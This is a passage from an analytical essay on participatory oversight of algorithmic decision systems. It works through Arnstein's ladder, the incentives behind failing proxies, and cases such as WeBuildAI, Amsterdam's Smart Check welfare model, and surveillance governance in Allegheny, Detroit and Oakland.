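Green's proposal would let the public approve or reject a system before an agency uses it. Participatory oversight goes further by giving affected people or their representatives some ongoing authority over whether and how an operator uses a system, including the system's proxy. In the benefits office, a panel of claimants might be able to block a new fraud label or make the office replace an old one.

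Several familiar practices resemble participatory oversight but don't give affected people the same authority. In a consultation, the operator asks for views and may ignore them. In an expert audit, specialists examine the system, and affected people may never hear about it. In participatory design, future users help to design a product. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) traces participatory methods to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s, who wanted workers to have more control over wages and tasks. Large American companies used participatory design in the same period to make better office technology at lower cost, whether or not the participants gained anything. A proxy can also fail years after a design project has ended.

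Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that people already participate in machine learning without noticing, for example when they rate an Uber driver or pick out pictures to prove they are human. This is unpaid work that improves somebody else's product. They warn against "participation-washing", in which an organization passes off exploitative or empty involvement as partnership.

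### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts participatory practices by how much power participants have over the result. Its examples come from American programs against poverty and urban decay.

| Rung | What participants can do | Arnstein's name for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the program | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Outvote or veto officials | Citizen power |
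| 6. Partnership | Negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone | Citizen power |
| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials decide | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Tokenism |
| 3. Informing | Hear about plans | Tokenism |
| 2. Therapy | Receive treatment for their supposed faults | Nonparticipation |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to officials' plans | Nonparticipation |

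Oversight is participatory only if it reaches at least the partnership rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. A claimant who holds one of nine seats on an agency's AI board is on the placation rung, below partnership, no matter how often the board meets.

Arnstein describes a partnership in Philadelphia under Model Cities, a federal program for poor neighborhoods. Residents won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month. They used the money to pay their own organizers and planners and to give citizen leaders $7 per meeting. Officials could not send a plan to the city council until they had settled any differences with the residents' organization, though the council kept the final veto. Only about 15 of the program's first 75 cities shared power to a significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry residents demanded it.

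The ladder ranks arrangements by power, not by results, and even a low rung can be enough to correct a mistake. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare checks, so the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents were only consulted, but this worked because the planners were willing to listen. With more power, the residents could have prevailed even if the planners had been unwilling.

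### The argument

The case for participatory oversight combines claims that different authors make separately:

1. Choosing a proxy is partly a choice of values.
2. Affected people see gaps between proxy and goal that the operator's data hide.
3. Operators often gain from keeping a failing proxy.
4. Appeals and staff review rarely change the proxy.
5. Affected people with real authority would correct a failing proxy more often than others would.

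The conclusion is that affected people should share authority over the proxy. The argument does not necessarily support giving them full control.

### Whether a proxy is a choice of values

In *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, Kasy (2025) argues that uses of AI are typically controversial because people disagree about the objective, not because the software fails to achieve it. One of Kasy's examples is software that screens out job applicants who might join a union. If it works perfectly, the employer is satisfied and the applicants are worse off, so better measurement would not end the dispute.

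This is strictly a disagreement about the goal, but even people who agree on a goal have to make value judgments when they choose a proxy. Manheim notes that the properties people want in a metric, such as fairness, speed, clarity and resistance to corruption, often conflict. A fraud label that is cheap and quick for the benefits office may be unfair to people with irregular pay.

Operators also make value judgments when they turn scores into decisions. Moon and Guha compare strict ranking by category with weighted allocation, which reserves a share of places for each category. Suppose the housing program with 80 people in its top category and 40 in its second used weighted allocation and reserved three quarters of its places for the top category.

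| Places available | Strict ranking: chance in top category | Strict ranking: chance in second category | Weighted: chance in top category | Weighted: chance in second category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 94% | 63% |
| 60 | 75% | 0% | 56% | 38% |

Both versions use the same assessments of the same people. When the budget shrinks, strict ranking leaves the second category with nothing, and no measurement can establish whether that is right.

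A skeptic can accept all this and reply that legislatures already settle such questions. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against Democratizing AI*, argues that wider public participation in decisions about AI overlaps with existing governance and does not answer a demand for legitimacy. Birhane and colleagues favor participation, but they agree that projects run by companies or parallel institutions cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state enforces laws by coercion. A legislature also answers to taxpayers and future claimants, who would have no seat on a panel of current claimants. Robodebt supports the skeptic, because the law already based benefits on fortnightly income and recipients mainly needed the department to obey it.

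However, laws seldom specify a label or a threshold. Wang and colleagues observe that government agencies that buy automated systems often don't recognize that they are delegating policy to the developer. Similarly, a hospital that bought the care-program software also adopted its developer's decision to predict cost.

Elected bodies can also overlook the people a decision affects most. Arnstein recounts a dispute from the 1960s in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that city councils represented their communities. Adam Walinsky replied with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor part of New York with 450,000 people. It had one high school, had received no urban renewal money in the program's first 15 years, and got its first member of Congress only in 1968, after a lawsuit.

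This answers the claim that legislatures have already made the choice, but it doesn't show that affected people should make it. An agency could instead publish its proposed proxy and let legislators vote on it. Kasy also relies on the principle that people affected by an algorithmic decision should have a say over it.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, suggest a less demanding standard. They call a model valid if it is sound and useful to the client, and legitimate if its provider has convinced the people it deals with and sought out as many different counterarguments as possible. Their example is a RAND Corporation study of where to put fire stations, commissioned by New York's fire department around 1970. The study succeeded technically, but political and union opposition greatly reduced the effect of its proposals. By this standard, an operator should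 seek out and answer claimants' objections, but need not give claimants a vote.

### What affected people can see

Thomas and Uminsky propose three remedies for overreliance on metrics: use several metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve the people the metrics will affect most, from the start of development. They quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can know in advance everything users will experience, so nobody can know in advance which metrics would capture it. A Universal Credit claimant who received two paychecks in one counting period had this kind of experience.

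Several metrics are harder to game than one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including mentoring and quality of work. But an office that can check only 100 of 10,000 claims must combine its metrics into a single ranking, so it has to decide how much each one counts. Thomas and Uminsky give much more evidence that metrics fail than that the remedies they propose work. They want affected people "closely involved" but don't propose giving them authority, so an operator could adopt all three remedies and still do no more than consult those people.

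The health-cost score is a serious counterexample to the claim that affected people see what operators miss, because outside researchers, not patients, exposed its fault. Thomas and Uminsky describe a similar case, in which researchers examined what best predicted strokes in medical records. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, although none is a plausible cause of stroke. The model mostly identified people who use a lot of health care. Patients could not have noticed this from their own experience alone, because it took medical knowledge and access to the model.

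The claim is more defensible if it covers only what people can learn from their own lives. A claimant may know that a discrepancy comes from an employer's delay. Comparing groups requires other people's records, but personal experience can suggest what to compare. Patients who could not get time off work or find transport could have told analysts that low spending did not mean good health, which the analysts could then have tested in the records.

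A panel would therefore need a right to the operator's data and an analyst who works for the panel. Arnstein similarly argues that residents' groups bargain best when they can hire and fire their own technicians. A panel of patients without these resources would probably have missed the problem with the cost score. The operator would also have to look for patients the score had passed over, since few of them would know they had a reason to volunteer.

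Affected people also know the value of things that a proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision can keep improving results, and this knowledge is one of the conditions of their proof. The knowledge is partial, because a claimant knows how much a late payment hurts but may not know how much good advice matters to someone else.

### Who gains from a failing proxy

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) analyzes the incentives of operators and developers. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but has interests of its own. Cofone and Strandburg treat public agencies, and to varying degrees companies, as agents of the public. These agents can cite worries about gaming or trade secrets to hide a proxy that serves themselves.

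Suppose the benefits office loses $1,000 whenever it fails to stop an improper payment. Wrongly stopping a proper one costs the office $100 in staff time and costs the claimant another $900. If p is the probability that a payment is improper, an office that counts only its own losses will stop the payment when

1,000p > 100(1 − p),

which means whenever p is above 9 percent. If it also counted the claimant's loss, it would stop payments only when p was above 50 percent. Just above the lower threshold, about ten in eleven stops are wrong, yet the office has no financial reason to change its rule. Nobody there has to dislike claimants for this to happen.

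Other operators lose money or reputation when a proxy fails. Amazon developed software to screen job applications, found in testing that it disadvantaged women, and scrapped it. The maker of the health software helped to test a new label. Wang and colleagues report that Epic, a health technology company, claimed its sepsis tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on the standard measure of ranking. After researchers measured 0.63 and the press reported it, Epic stopped selling the tool in its one-size-fits-all form. We can't tell from these cases how often operators gain from a failing proxy, so saying that they often do is a guess until somebody counts the cases.

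Where operators do gain, independent scrutiny might change their incentives without participation. Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosure in stages. An operator would first reveal its error rates and how its decisions are distributed across groups. This information would not help anyone game or copy the system. Large differences between groups, or many more errors in one direction than in the other, would create a presumption in favor of further disclosure, so the operator would have to justify the pattern or reveal more, such as the characteristics of its training data. The benefits office in the example would have to explain why it wrongly stops so many payments and misses so few improper ones. This would cost less than a panel and could protect people who don't know that the system exists.

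But somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Judged by cost, the health score treated Black and White patients about equally, so an auditor who accepted cost as the label could have approved it. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* also warns that metrics cause their own problems in audits, and cites Goodhart's law. An operator that knows how an auditor will test its system can improve the test results without improving the system's decisions. If the operator also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

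The law could require independently appointed auditors to test a system against several outcomes, and they might well have caught the problem with the cost label. Participation is therefore not the only way to correct an operator's incentives. Its advantage is that members harmed by the proxy already have a reason to object, while an auditor's motivation depends on how the job is designed.

### Whether other checks are enough

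The claim that appeals and staff review rarely change a proxy rests on a few cases. In Robodebt, the tribunal rejected averaging, but the department kept using it. In Allegheny County, call screeners reduced racial disparities while the label stayed the same. Wang and colleagues describe a third case, in the Netherlands, where an algorithm led to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents. Many decisions used incorrect data, but the parents could not get them corrected, and the scandal eventually brought down the government.

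These cases became well known because correction failed, so they may exaggerate how often correction fails. An agency that quietly replaced a label after 20 successful appeals would attract little attention. The DWP promised to retrain its model after it compared the model's flags with its staff's decisions. Nobody appears to have counted how often appeals and staff review lead to a new proxy.

If existing checks are weak, governments could also strengthen them instead of sharing authority. Wang and colleagues propose to reverse the burden of proof for what they call predictive optimization, meaning the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible applications, and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the health-cost score.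 They looked for seven flaws in each:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The label may differ from the real goal.
- The people in the data may differ from the people the system judges.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Technical changes cannot remove unfair differences between groups.
- People cannot adequately contest decisions.
- People change their behavior in response to the system.

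They found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in every application. They conclude that people should presume any such system illegitimate unless its developer can justify it, and offer 27 questions for the developer to answer.

The evidence is uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance score, all seven findings are only partial, which can mean that the evidence comes from a similar application. Wang and colleagues chose systems that were consequential, widespread and well documented, so the eight systems cannot show how common these flaws are among all 47. They extend their conclusion to other systems by arguing that the flaws arise from steps common to all predictive optimization. The presumption would not have covered Robodebt, which used a fixed formula instead of a learned prediction.

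Wang and colleagues' proposal would relieve affected people of having to prove that a proxy has failed, but it does not specify who should judge the operator's justification. They require, at a minimum, that a system be as accurate, fair and efficient as its developer claims. They regret that developers rarely deliberate with the people affected, but they don't make deliberation a condition. A competent regulator could enforce their presumption without a panel, and participatory oversight would then do little more to correct proxies. It would add more where no such regulator exists or where the regulator accepts operators' labels.

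### Whether affected people would do better

A panel may fail to represent the people most at risk. Birhane and colleagues warn that participatory projects typically leave out the worst-off, including people with low literacy, little time or few connections. Arnstein cites a 1968 study in which federal housing officials found that participants in Model Cities came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed, the young or the very poor.

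Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), a later version of Kasy's paper, suggests choosing members by lot, as courts choose jurors. Another option is liquid democracy, in which people vote on an issue themselves or delegate their vote to anyone they trust. A lottery can reach people who would never volunteer, but a small panel can easily miss a small group. If 5 percent of claimants have a certain problem, a random panel of 12 has a 54 percent chance of including none of them, and a panel of 50 still has an 8 percent chance. Reserved seats would solve this only if the organizers already knew which groups mattered.

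Affected people also disagree, and sometimes one group gains from a proxy that harms another. A new label for the care program would have moved places from some patients to others. About one in eight of the patients Obermeyer and colleagues studied was Black, so a panel with the same racial makeup could have voted by majority to keep the cost label. To protect a minority, a panel might let a few members demand that a proxy be tested against other outcomes, or temporarily block its use. But a minority that benefits from a bad proxy could use the same powers to delay its replacement.

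Some members may want a proxy that is easy to game, or may pass on what they learn. Operators' staff face similar temptations, as the English hospital targets showed. A panel can also judge a proxy without seeing the details that would make it easy to game. Members would still need rules on conflicts of interest, especially for any member the operator was investigating.

Taking part also uses time that people may not have. In many Model Cities neighborhoods, residents attended three to five meetings a week, and most didn't know they could claim babysitting and transport expenses. Himmelreich objects that broad participation requires so many resources that it leads to injustice. Sloane and colleagues conclude instead that organizations should recognize participation as work and offer to pay for it.

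Paying panel members can be affordable for a large system. Fifteen members who meet for three hours a month at $30 an hour would cost $16,200 a year. With an analyst at $100,000, the total is about $12 for each of the benefits office's 10,000 claims. For an office with 500 claims, it would be $232 per claim. A vendor that sells one product to hundreds of small offices could not easily fund a panel in each, and a single national panel might know little about local conditions. Sloane and colleagues argue that meaningful participation depends on context, which conflicts with the industry's aim of selling the same product everywhere.

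Members also have to learn enough to decide. Autor (2026), in a favorable review of Kasy's book, compares this to road safety. People can vote on who has the right of way at a crosswalk without being automotive engineers, and they can decide what a system should maximize without understanding neural networks. The comparison is persuasive for choosing whether a care program should serve the sickest patients or prevent expensive crises, but less so for judging whether hospital visits or laboratory results measure sickness better, since that takes data and training.

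An operator can also use a panel to gain approval without giving up control. Birhane and colleagues compare this danger to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which used local chiefs to enforce colonial laws and make those laws appear to have local consent. A panel has little power over an operator that appoints its members, sets its agenda and can dissolve it. Birhane and colleagues contrast this with Māori communities in New Zealand, who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in 2018 and then refused to let companies have the data. They could refuse because they controlled the data. Benefit claimants usually control nothing the operator wants, so their authority would have to come from law or from an agreement that the operator could not cancel alone.

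Finally, a panel that can replace a failing proxy can also replace a sound one with one that fails. Suppose 20 of 100 offices have failing proxies. If their panels fix 12 of those but replace 16 of the 80 sound proxies with failing ones, the number of offices with failing proxies rises from 20 to 24. A fair comparison of panels with auditors or regulators has to count both the failing proxies each fixes and the sound ones each makes worse.

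Birhane and colleagues caution that many benefits of participation, such as a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure. But researchers could more easily test whether panels correct proxies. They could randomly assign some offices a panel with authority and others an independent auditor, then compare each office's proxy with carefully checked outcomes before and after the assignment.

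### What the argument can do without

Four of the five premises are empirical. The other, that a proxy is partly a choice of values, rests mostly on an analysis of what choosing a proxy involves. An argument about correcting errors depends on whether affected people with authority would correct them better than others. The premises about their inside knowledge, the operator's incentives and the weakness of other checks are reasons to expect that they would. If trials showed this directly, supporters would not need those three premises. Panels could also do badly even if all three were true, for example because they had no access to data.

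The argument about correcting errors does not depend on the premise about values either. Even if everyone agreed on the goal, it would still make sense to give authority to whoever best kept the proxy close to that goal.

A separate argument rests on the principle that people should share control over value judgments that others impose on them, and it does not depend on any claim about who corrects proxies best. Its supporters have to defend that principle and explain why a panel would honor it better than an elected legislature. They must also accept that affected people would keep their share of authority even where an expert regulator would make fewer mistakes.

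The principle is more plausible for some systems than for others. Wang and colleagues argue that a system needs more justification when its decisions have severe consequences, when people cannot go elsewhere, and when it imposes burdens instead of offering opportunities. A defendant facing jail has a much stronger claim to a say over the risk score than a customer has to a say over an algorithm that targets vacation ads.

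## What happened where affected people were given a say

Most participatory projects provide little evidence on whether affected people would correct a failing proxy, because participants had no authority over one. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research articles about AI systems designed with participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the articles' authors.

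| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Influence the user interface | 80 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, its features, its objective or its thresholds | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out the use of AI | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. In 68, they asked people about their preferences or values, for example in surveys, interviews or role-play. Fifty-seven of those projects consulted people only once. One interviewee said "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Other interviewees blamed deadlines, short-term funding and performance targets set by management.

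The zero in the last row is partly due to how the team chose its sample. If participants had persuaded a team not to use AI, that project would probably not have led to an article about designing an AI system. The sample also leaves out arrangements that unions or city councils set up without researchers. But the choice of sample doesn't explain why only one project in ten let participants give input on the model.

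### A food charity's allocation rule

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, gave participants much more influence. The researchers spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers on its staff chose which organization received each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 percent of the organizations got 70 percent of the donations.

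The nonprofit wanted software to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance. The researchers recruited 23 participants (counting one couple as a single participant): 3 staff members, 6 volunteers, 8 people from recipient organizations and 6 from donor organizations. Fifteen completed every session.

The researchers first chose the factors the rule could use, from those that people had mentioned most in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. They included distance, the poverty rate in the recipient's area and the time since its last donation. Each participant then compared pairs of imaginary recipients, and software worked out how much weight the participant gave to each factor. If x lists a recipient's factors and β lists the participant's weights, the recipient's score is

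U(x) = β · x,

which means multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand. After seeing how both versions handled new cases, ten preferred the one the software had learned and five preferred their own.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m recipients, the one in position k gets m − k points from each vote. On average, participants thought the nonprofit's staff should have 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent.

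Suppose there are three possible recipients, and everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A | B | C |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | C | B | A |
| Volunteers | 19 | B | C | A |
| Donors | 11 | B | A | C |

A first choice is worth 2 points and a second choice 1 point, so A gets 103 points, B gets 130 and C gets 67. B scores highest although only 30 of the 100 votes ranked it first, because no group ranked it last. The dispatcher sees the twelve highest-scoring recipients, with an explanation of the votes, and makes the final choice.

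Lee and colleagues tested the rule on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers' real ones.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organizations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Inequality between organizations (0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
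| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, donations went to poorer areas and were spread more evenly, without longer drives. But the simulation applied only some of the constraints dispatchers face, and the nonprofit had not yet used the rule. The comparison was also between a formula and busy dispatchers, so it cannot show what participation contributed. A rule the researchers wrote themselves from the same factors might have done just as well. Choosing recipients at random spread the donations even more evenly, with an inequality score of 32. To isolate the effect of participation, a trial would have to compare the participants' rule with one that experts built from the same data.

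The people who ate the food did not take part in the project. The nonprofit had no contact details for them, and they generally did not know how the food reached them, so staff of the recipient organizations represented them. All but one of the participants were white, and Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more widely.

The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One staff member gave most weight to poverty and income when she wrote a rule by hand, but when she compared pairs of recipients she thought about daily operations and focused on travel time. The staff had also assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but learned that some gave recipients' needs equal weight. The exercise corrected an assumption that could have been built into an algorithm, though there was no failing algorithm to fix.

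### Amsterdam's Smart Check

People on welfare in Amsterdam had a formal say but no vote. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of the investigations into applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, is the main account.

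The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted this label was open to subjective interpretation.

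In the fall of 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, which advised the city on welfare and work. Its 15 members included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the Council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on Open Research Amsterdam, the Council objected to variables such as year of birth, the amount of personal data involved, and the lack of transparency and democratic control.

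The Council also called the model disproportionate, because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Caseworkers had flagged about 7 percent of people. Of 1,600 applications, that would be 48 fraudulent and 112 flagged, so even a perfect model that flagged as many people as the caseworkers did would flag 64 who had committed no fraud. Some of those 64 applications might contain honest mistakes worth correcting, so this doesn't prove the model was disproportionate, but the objection would apply even to an unbiased model.

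The Council had asked the city not to use a model at all. The city removed age and some other variables, which made the model more acceptable to its designers, but kept the label and went ahead. The Council had reached the rung of Arnstein's ladder called placation, where people can advise but officials decide.

### Bias tests and reweighting

The city tested the first model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, and found that it was biased against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

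| | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the third measure, the model was harder on Dutch nationals, because flags on them were more often wrong. By the second, it was harder on other nationals, because it flagged so many more of them. The two are connected:

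share of the group wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong.

For other nationals, 0.530 × 0.333 = 0.177. City officials made a value judgment to equalize the second measure across groups, because this would spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Among cases that had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to those involving people with a Western nationality and less to those involving people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not deserved one, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between characteristics more common among non-Western applicants and the need for an investigation.

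Before the change, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as applicants with a Western nationality. Afterwards the two rates were almost equal. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. If groups differ in how often there is something to find, some of these measures cannot be equal across groups at the same time.

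### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications over several months. A flag could now lead to an investigation, although an enforcement employee first checked whether the application deserved one, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers'. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

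The extra investigations probably happened because a threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, because staff had already picked those people out, but the share among ordinary applicants was much lower. This is the same kind of transfer error as in Cook County, and the city could have corrected it by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance because there were so few applications.

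The city gave a more favorable account on Open Research Amsterdam. It reported that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about false positives conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' finding, and the available figures cannot fully resolve the conflict. The model had replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, so there was no group of similar applications screened the old way. Privacy law also prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests itself and returned the totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

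According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot for this reason in November 2023, although the project manager had wanted another year of testing. The city council agreed with the decision in April 2024. Its members had first heard of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin. The city estimated that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

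The decision came 20 months after the Participation Council asked for it, but it is hard to say how much the Council contributed. The Council had warned of discrimination, which became the official reason for stopping. But the pilot's results were new evidence, and earlier that month Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the city, had also called for an end to the project.

If the Council had been able to veto the model, the city would have saved much of the money and applicants would have been spared the pilot, but the existing process would still have been unfair. The city tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. After the pilot, it went back to relying on them. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime Council member, said the group had always considered that process discriminatory too. A panel that can veto only software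 has no power over caseworkers' judgment, which can be just as bad a proxy.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The notice of repeal, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), says an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The city planned to replace it and meanwhile to consult organizations that represent welfare recipients. The notice doesn't mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the Council was abolished for opposing it.

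### Allegheny, Detroit and Oakland

Legal authority might have given the Participation Council's advice more force. To find out when participation limits what an agency can do, Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents about government technology in three American places: eight from Allegheny County, seven from Detroit and seven from Oakland, California. The documents include contracts, evaluations, ordinances and reports. Pandey and Saxena coded each one in five categories:

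- Voice representation: whether community members appear in quotations, in paraphrases, as statistics or not at all.
- Input language: what the document calls their contribution, such as "feedback" or "opposition".
- Decision language: how the institution justifies its decision, for example as "data-driven".
- Structural position: whether community views come up in the main argument or in an appendix.
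- Absence markers: claims that people made elsewhere on the public record but that the official document leaves out.

| | Who took part | When | With what power | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | Agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge | During the project, partly at early stages | Advice | No change to the label or the decision to deploy on record |
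| Detroit | Residents and civil rights groups | After the police had signed the contract | Testimony to the city council | The council extended the contract, then passed an ordinance on future purchases |
| Oakland | Nine volunteer commissioners | Before the city acquires surveillance technology | A recommendation the council must consider | New purchases need the commission's review and a council vote |

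Allegheny County wrote in its published answers to common questions that "Community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project". It mentioned six meetings about the screening tool but didn't report what anyone said at them. The people named in a separate evaluation are mostly professionals. None of the 22 documents records that families whose data the tool scores took part. Researchers who interviewed such families heard objections to treating poverty as a sign of risk to children, but Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which these objections were considered as a reason to change the design.

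In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or city council approval. Civil rights groups campaigned against it at several hearings before the council voted on an extension in September 2020. The organizer Tawana Petty objected that a majority-Black city was using a racially biased technology on its residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied that crime victims wanted every available tool. The council approved the extension. In Pandey and Saxena's reading, the council treated a claim of injustice as one preference to weigh against another.

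The next year, Detroit's council passed an ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. The ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", and Petty complained that the police would get to define them.

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organized against a surveillance center at the city's port. The city's surveillance ordinance allows the council to approve a new technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. But the commissioners had no full-time staff to get information from city departments. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to provide documents the commission had requested.

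Pandey and Saxena credit Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a power of refusal written into law beforehand, a reviewing body outside the agency, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reporting. This is plausible, but Oakland differs from the other two places in all four ways, so the comparison cannot show which conditions matter. The commission also only makes recommendations, and the city council holds the power to refuse. Pandey and Saxena don't count how many purchases the commission changed or stopped. Their evidence shows that Oakland has stronger rules, but it is little help in judging whether those rules led to better decisions.

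### Whether records filter out refusal

Pandey and Saxena call their explanation the "legibility trap". The term draws on the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify social life into standard categories so that they can administer it. An agency has to document participation to get credit for it, and it chooses the categories in advance, such as attendance, feedback themes and meetings held. A comment about data security fits these categories, but a demand not to deploy the system or a challenge to its premise does not, and tends to disappear from the record. On this account, a sincere official who keeps better records makes little difference, because the categories are already fixed.

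The six Allegheny meetings fit this account well. So does a short summary on Open Research Amsterdam, which lists Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and says that the Participation Council "provided valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". That sentence gives no indication that the Council's advice was to stop.

But the city's longer account on the same website reports that advice and the reasons for it. The opposition in Detroit was also on the public record when the council voted against it. Both governments knew that people wanted them to stop, but neither was obliged to. These cases support Pandey and Saxena's argument for legal authority better than their argument about filtering.

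They also argue that repeatedly asking people to testify without giving them a real response makes them less able to act politically. Their main evidence from the three cases is that Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted" after years of organizing. Her complaint is serious, but one person's account is not enough to distinguish this harm from the ordinary fatigue of a long campaign.

Documents are an incomplete guide to what happened, since an official may have changed a design because of something a parent said and never written it down. Pandey and Saxena reply that their subject is the record itself, which is fair as long as their conclusions are about the record. Yet their analysis of the 2020 Detroit hearing relies on a news story by the radio station WDET, so a journalist had already chosen what to include. Their introduction also places organizers' complaints about an "exigent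 circumstances" clause in Oakland, while their findings place them in Detroit. Both researchers coded all the documents and discussed their disagreements, but they did not publish how often they had agreed. They chose their three cases, all American and all with organized opposition, to illustrate different outcomes, so the cases cannot show how common the trap is.

They say they would be proved wrong by a public-sector system in use where good participatory design gave a community real accountability without outside legal authority. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed. WeBuildAI does not qualify, because it was for a nonprofit and had not gone into use. Smart Check comes closer, but the participants won only a change in the variables it used.

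### Participation as a proxy

If agencies get credit for documented participation, the number of meetings becomes a proxy, M, for the goal, G, which is affected people's influence over the system. Pandey and Saxena's argument then resembles Goodhart's law, but most of their evidence points to a mismatch between M and G. Six meetings attended mostly by professionals would be a poor measure of families' influence even if nobody had ever judged the county by its meetings. The claim that agencies fix their categories in advance also describes a measure that was poor from the start.

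A Goodhart effect would require the number of meetings to have been a better measure of influence before agencies were judged by it. Suppose four agencies hold meetings only when they want advice. Two hold two meetings each and change one decision as a result, and the other two hold six each and change three. The number of meetings is a good guide to influence. Then a law requires at least six meetings. The first two agencies each add four after signing their contracts, and still change only one decision. All four now report six meetings, so the count no longer distinguishes them. This would be an adversarial failure, in which the agencies game the measure.

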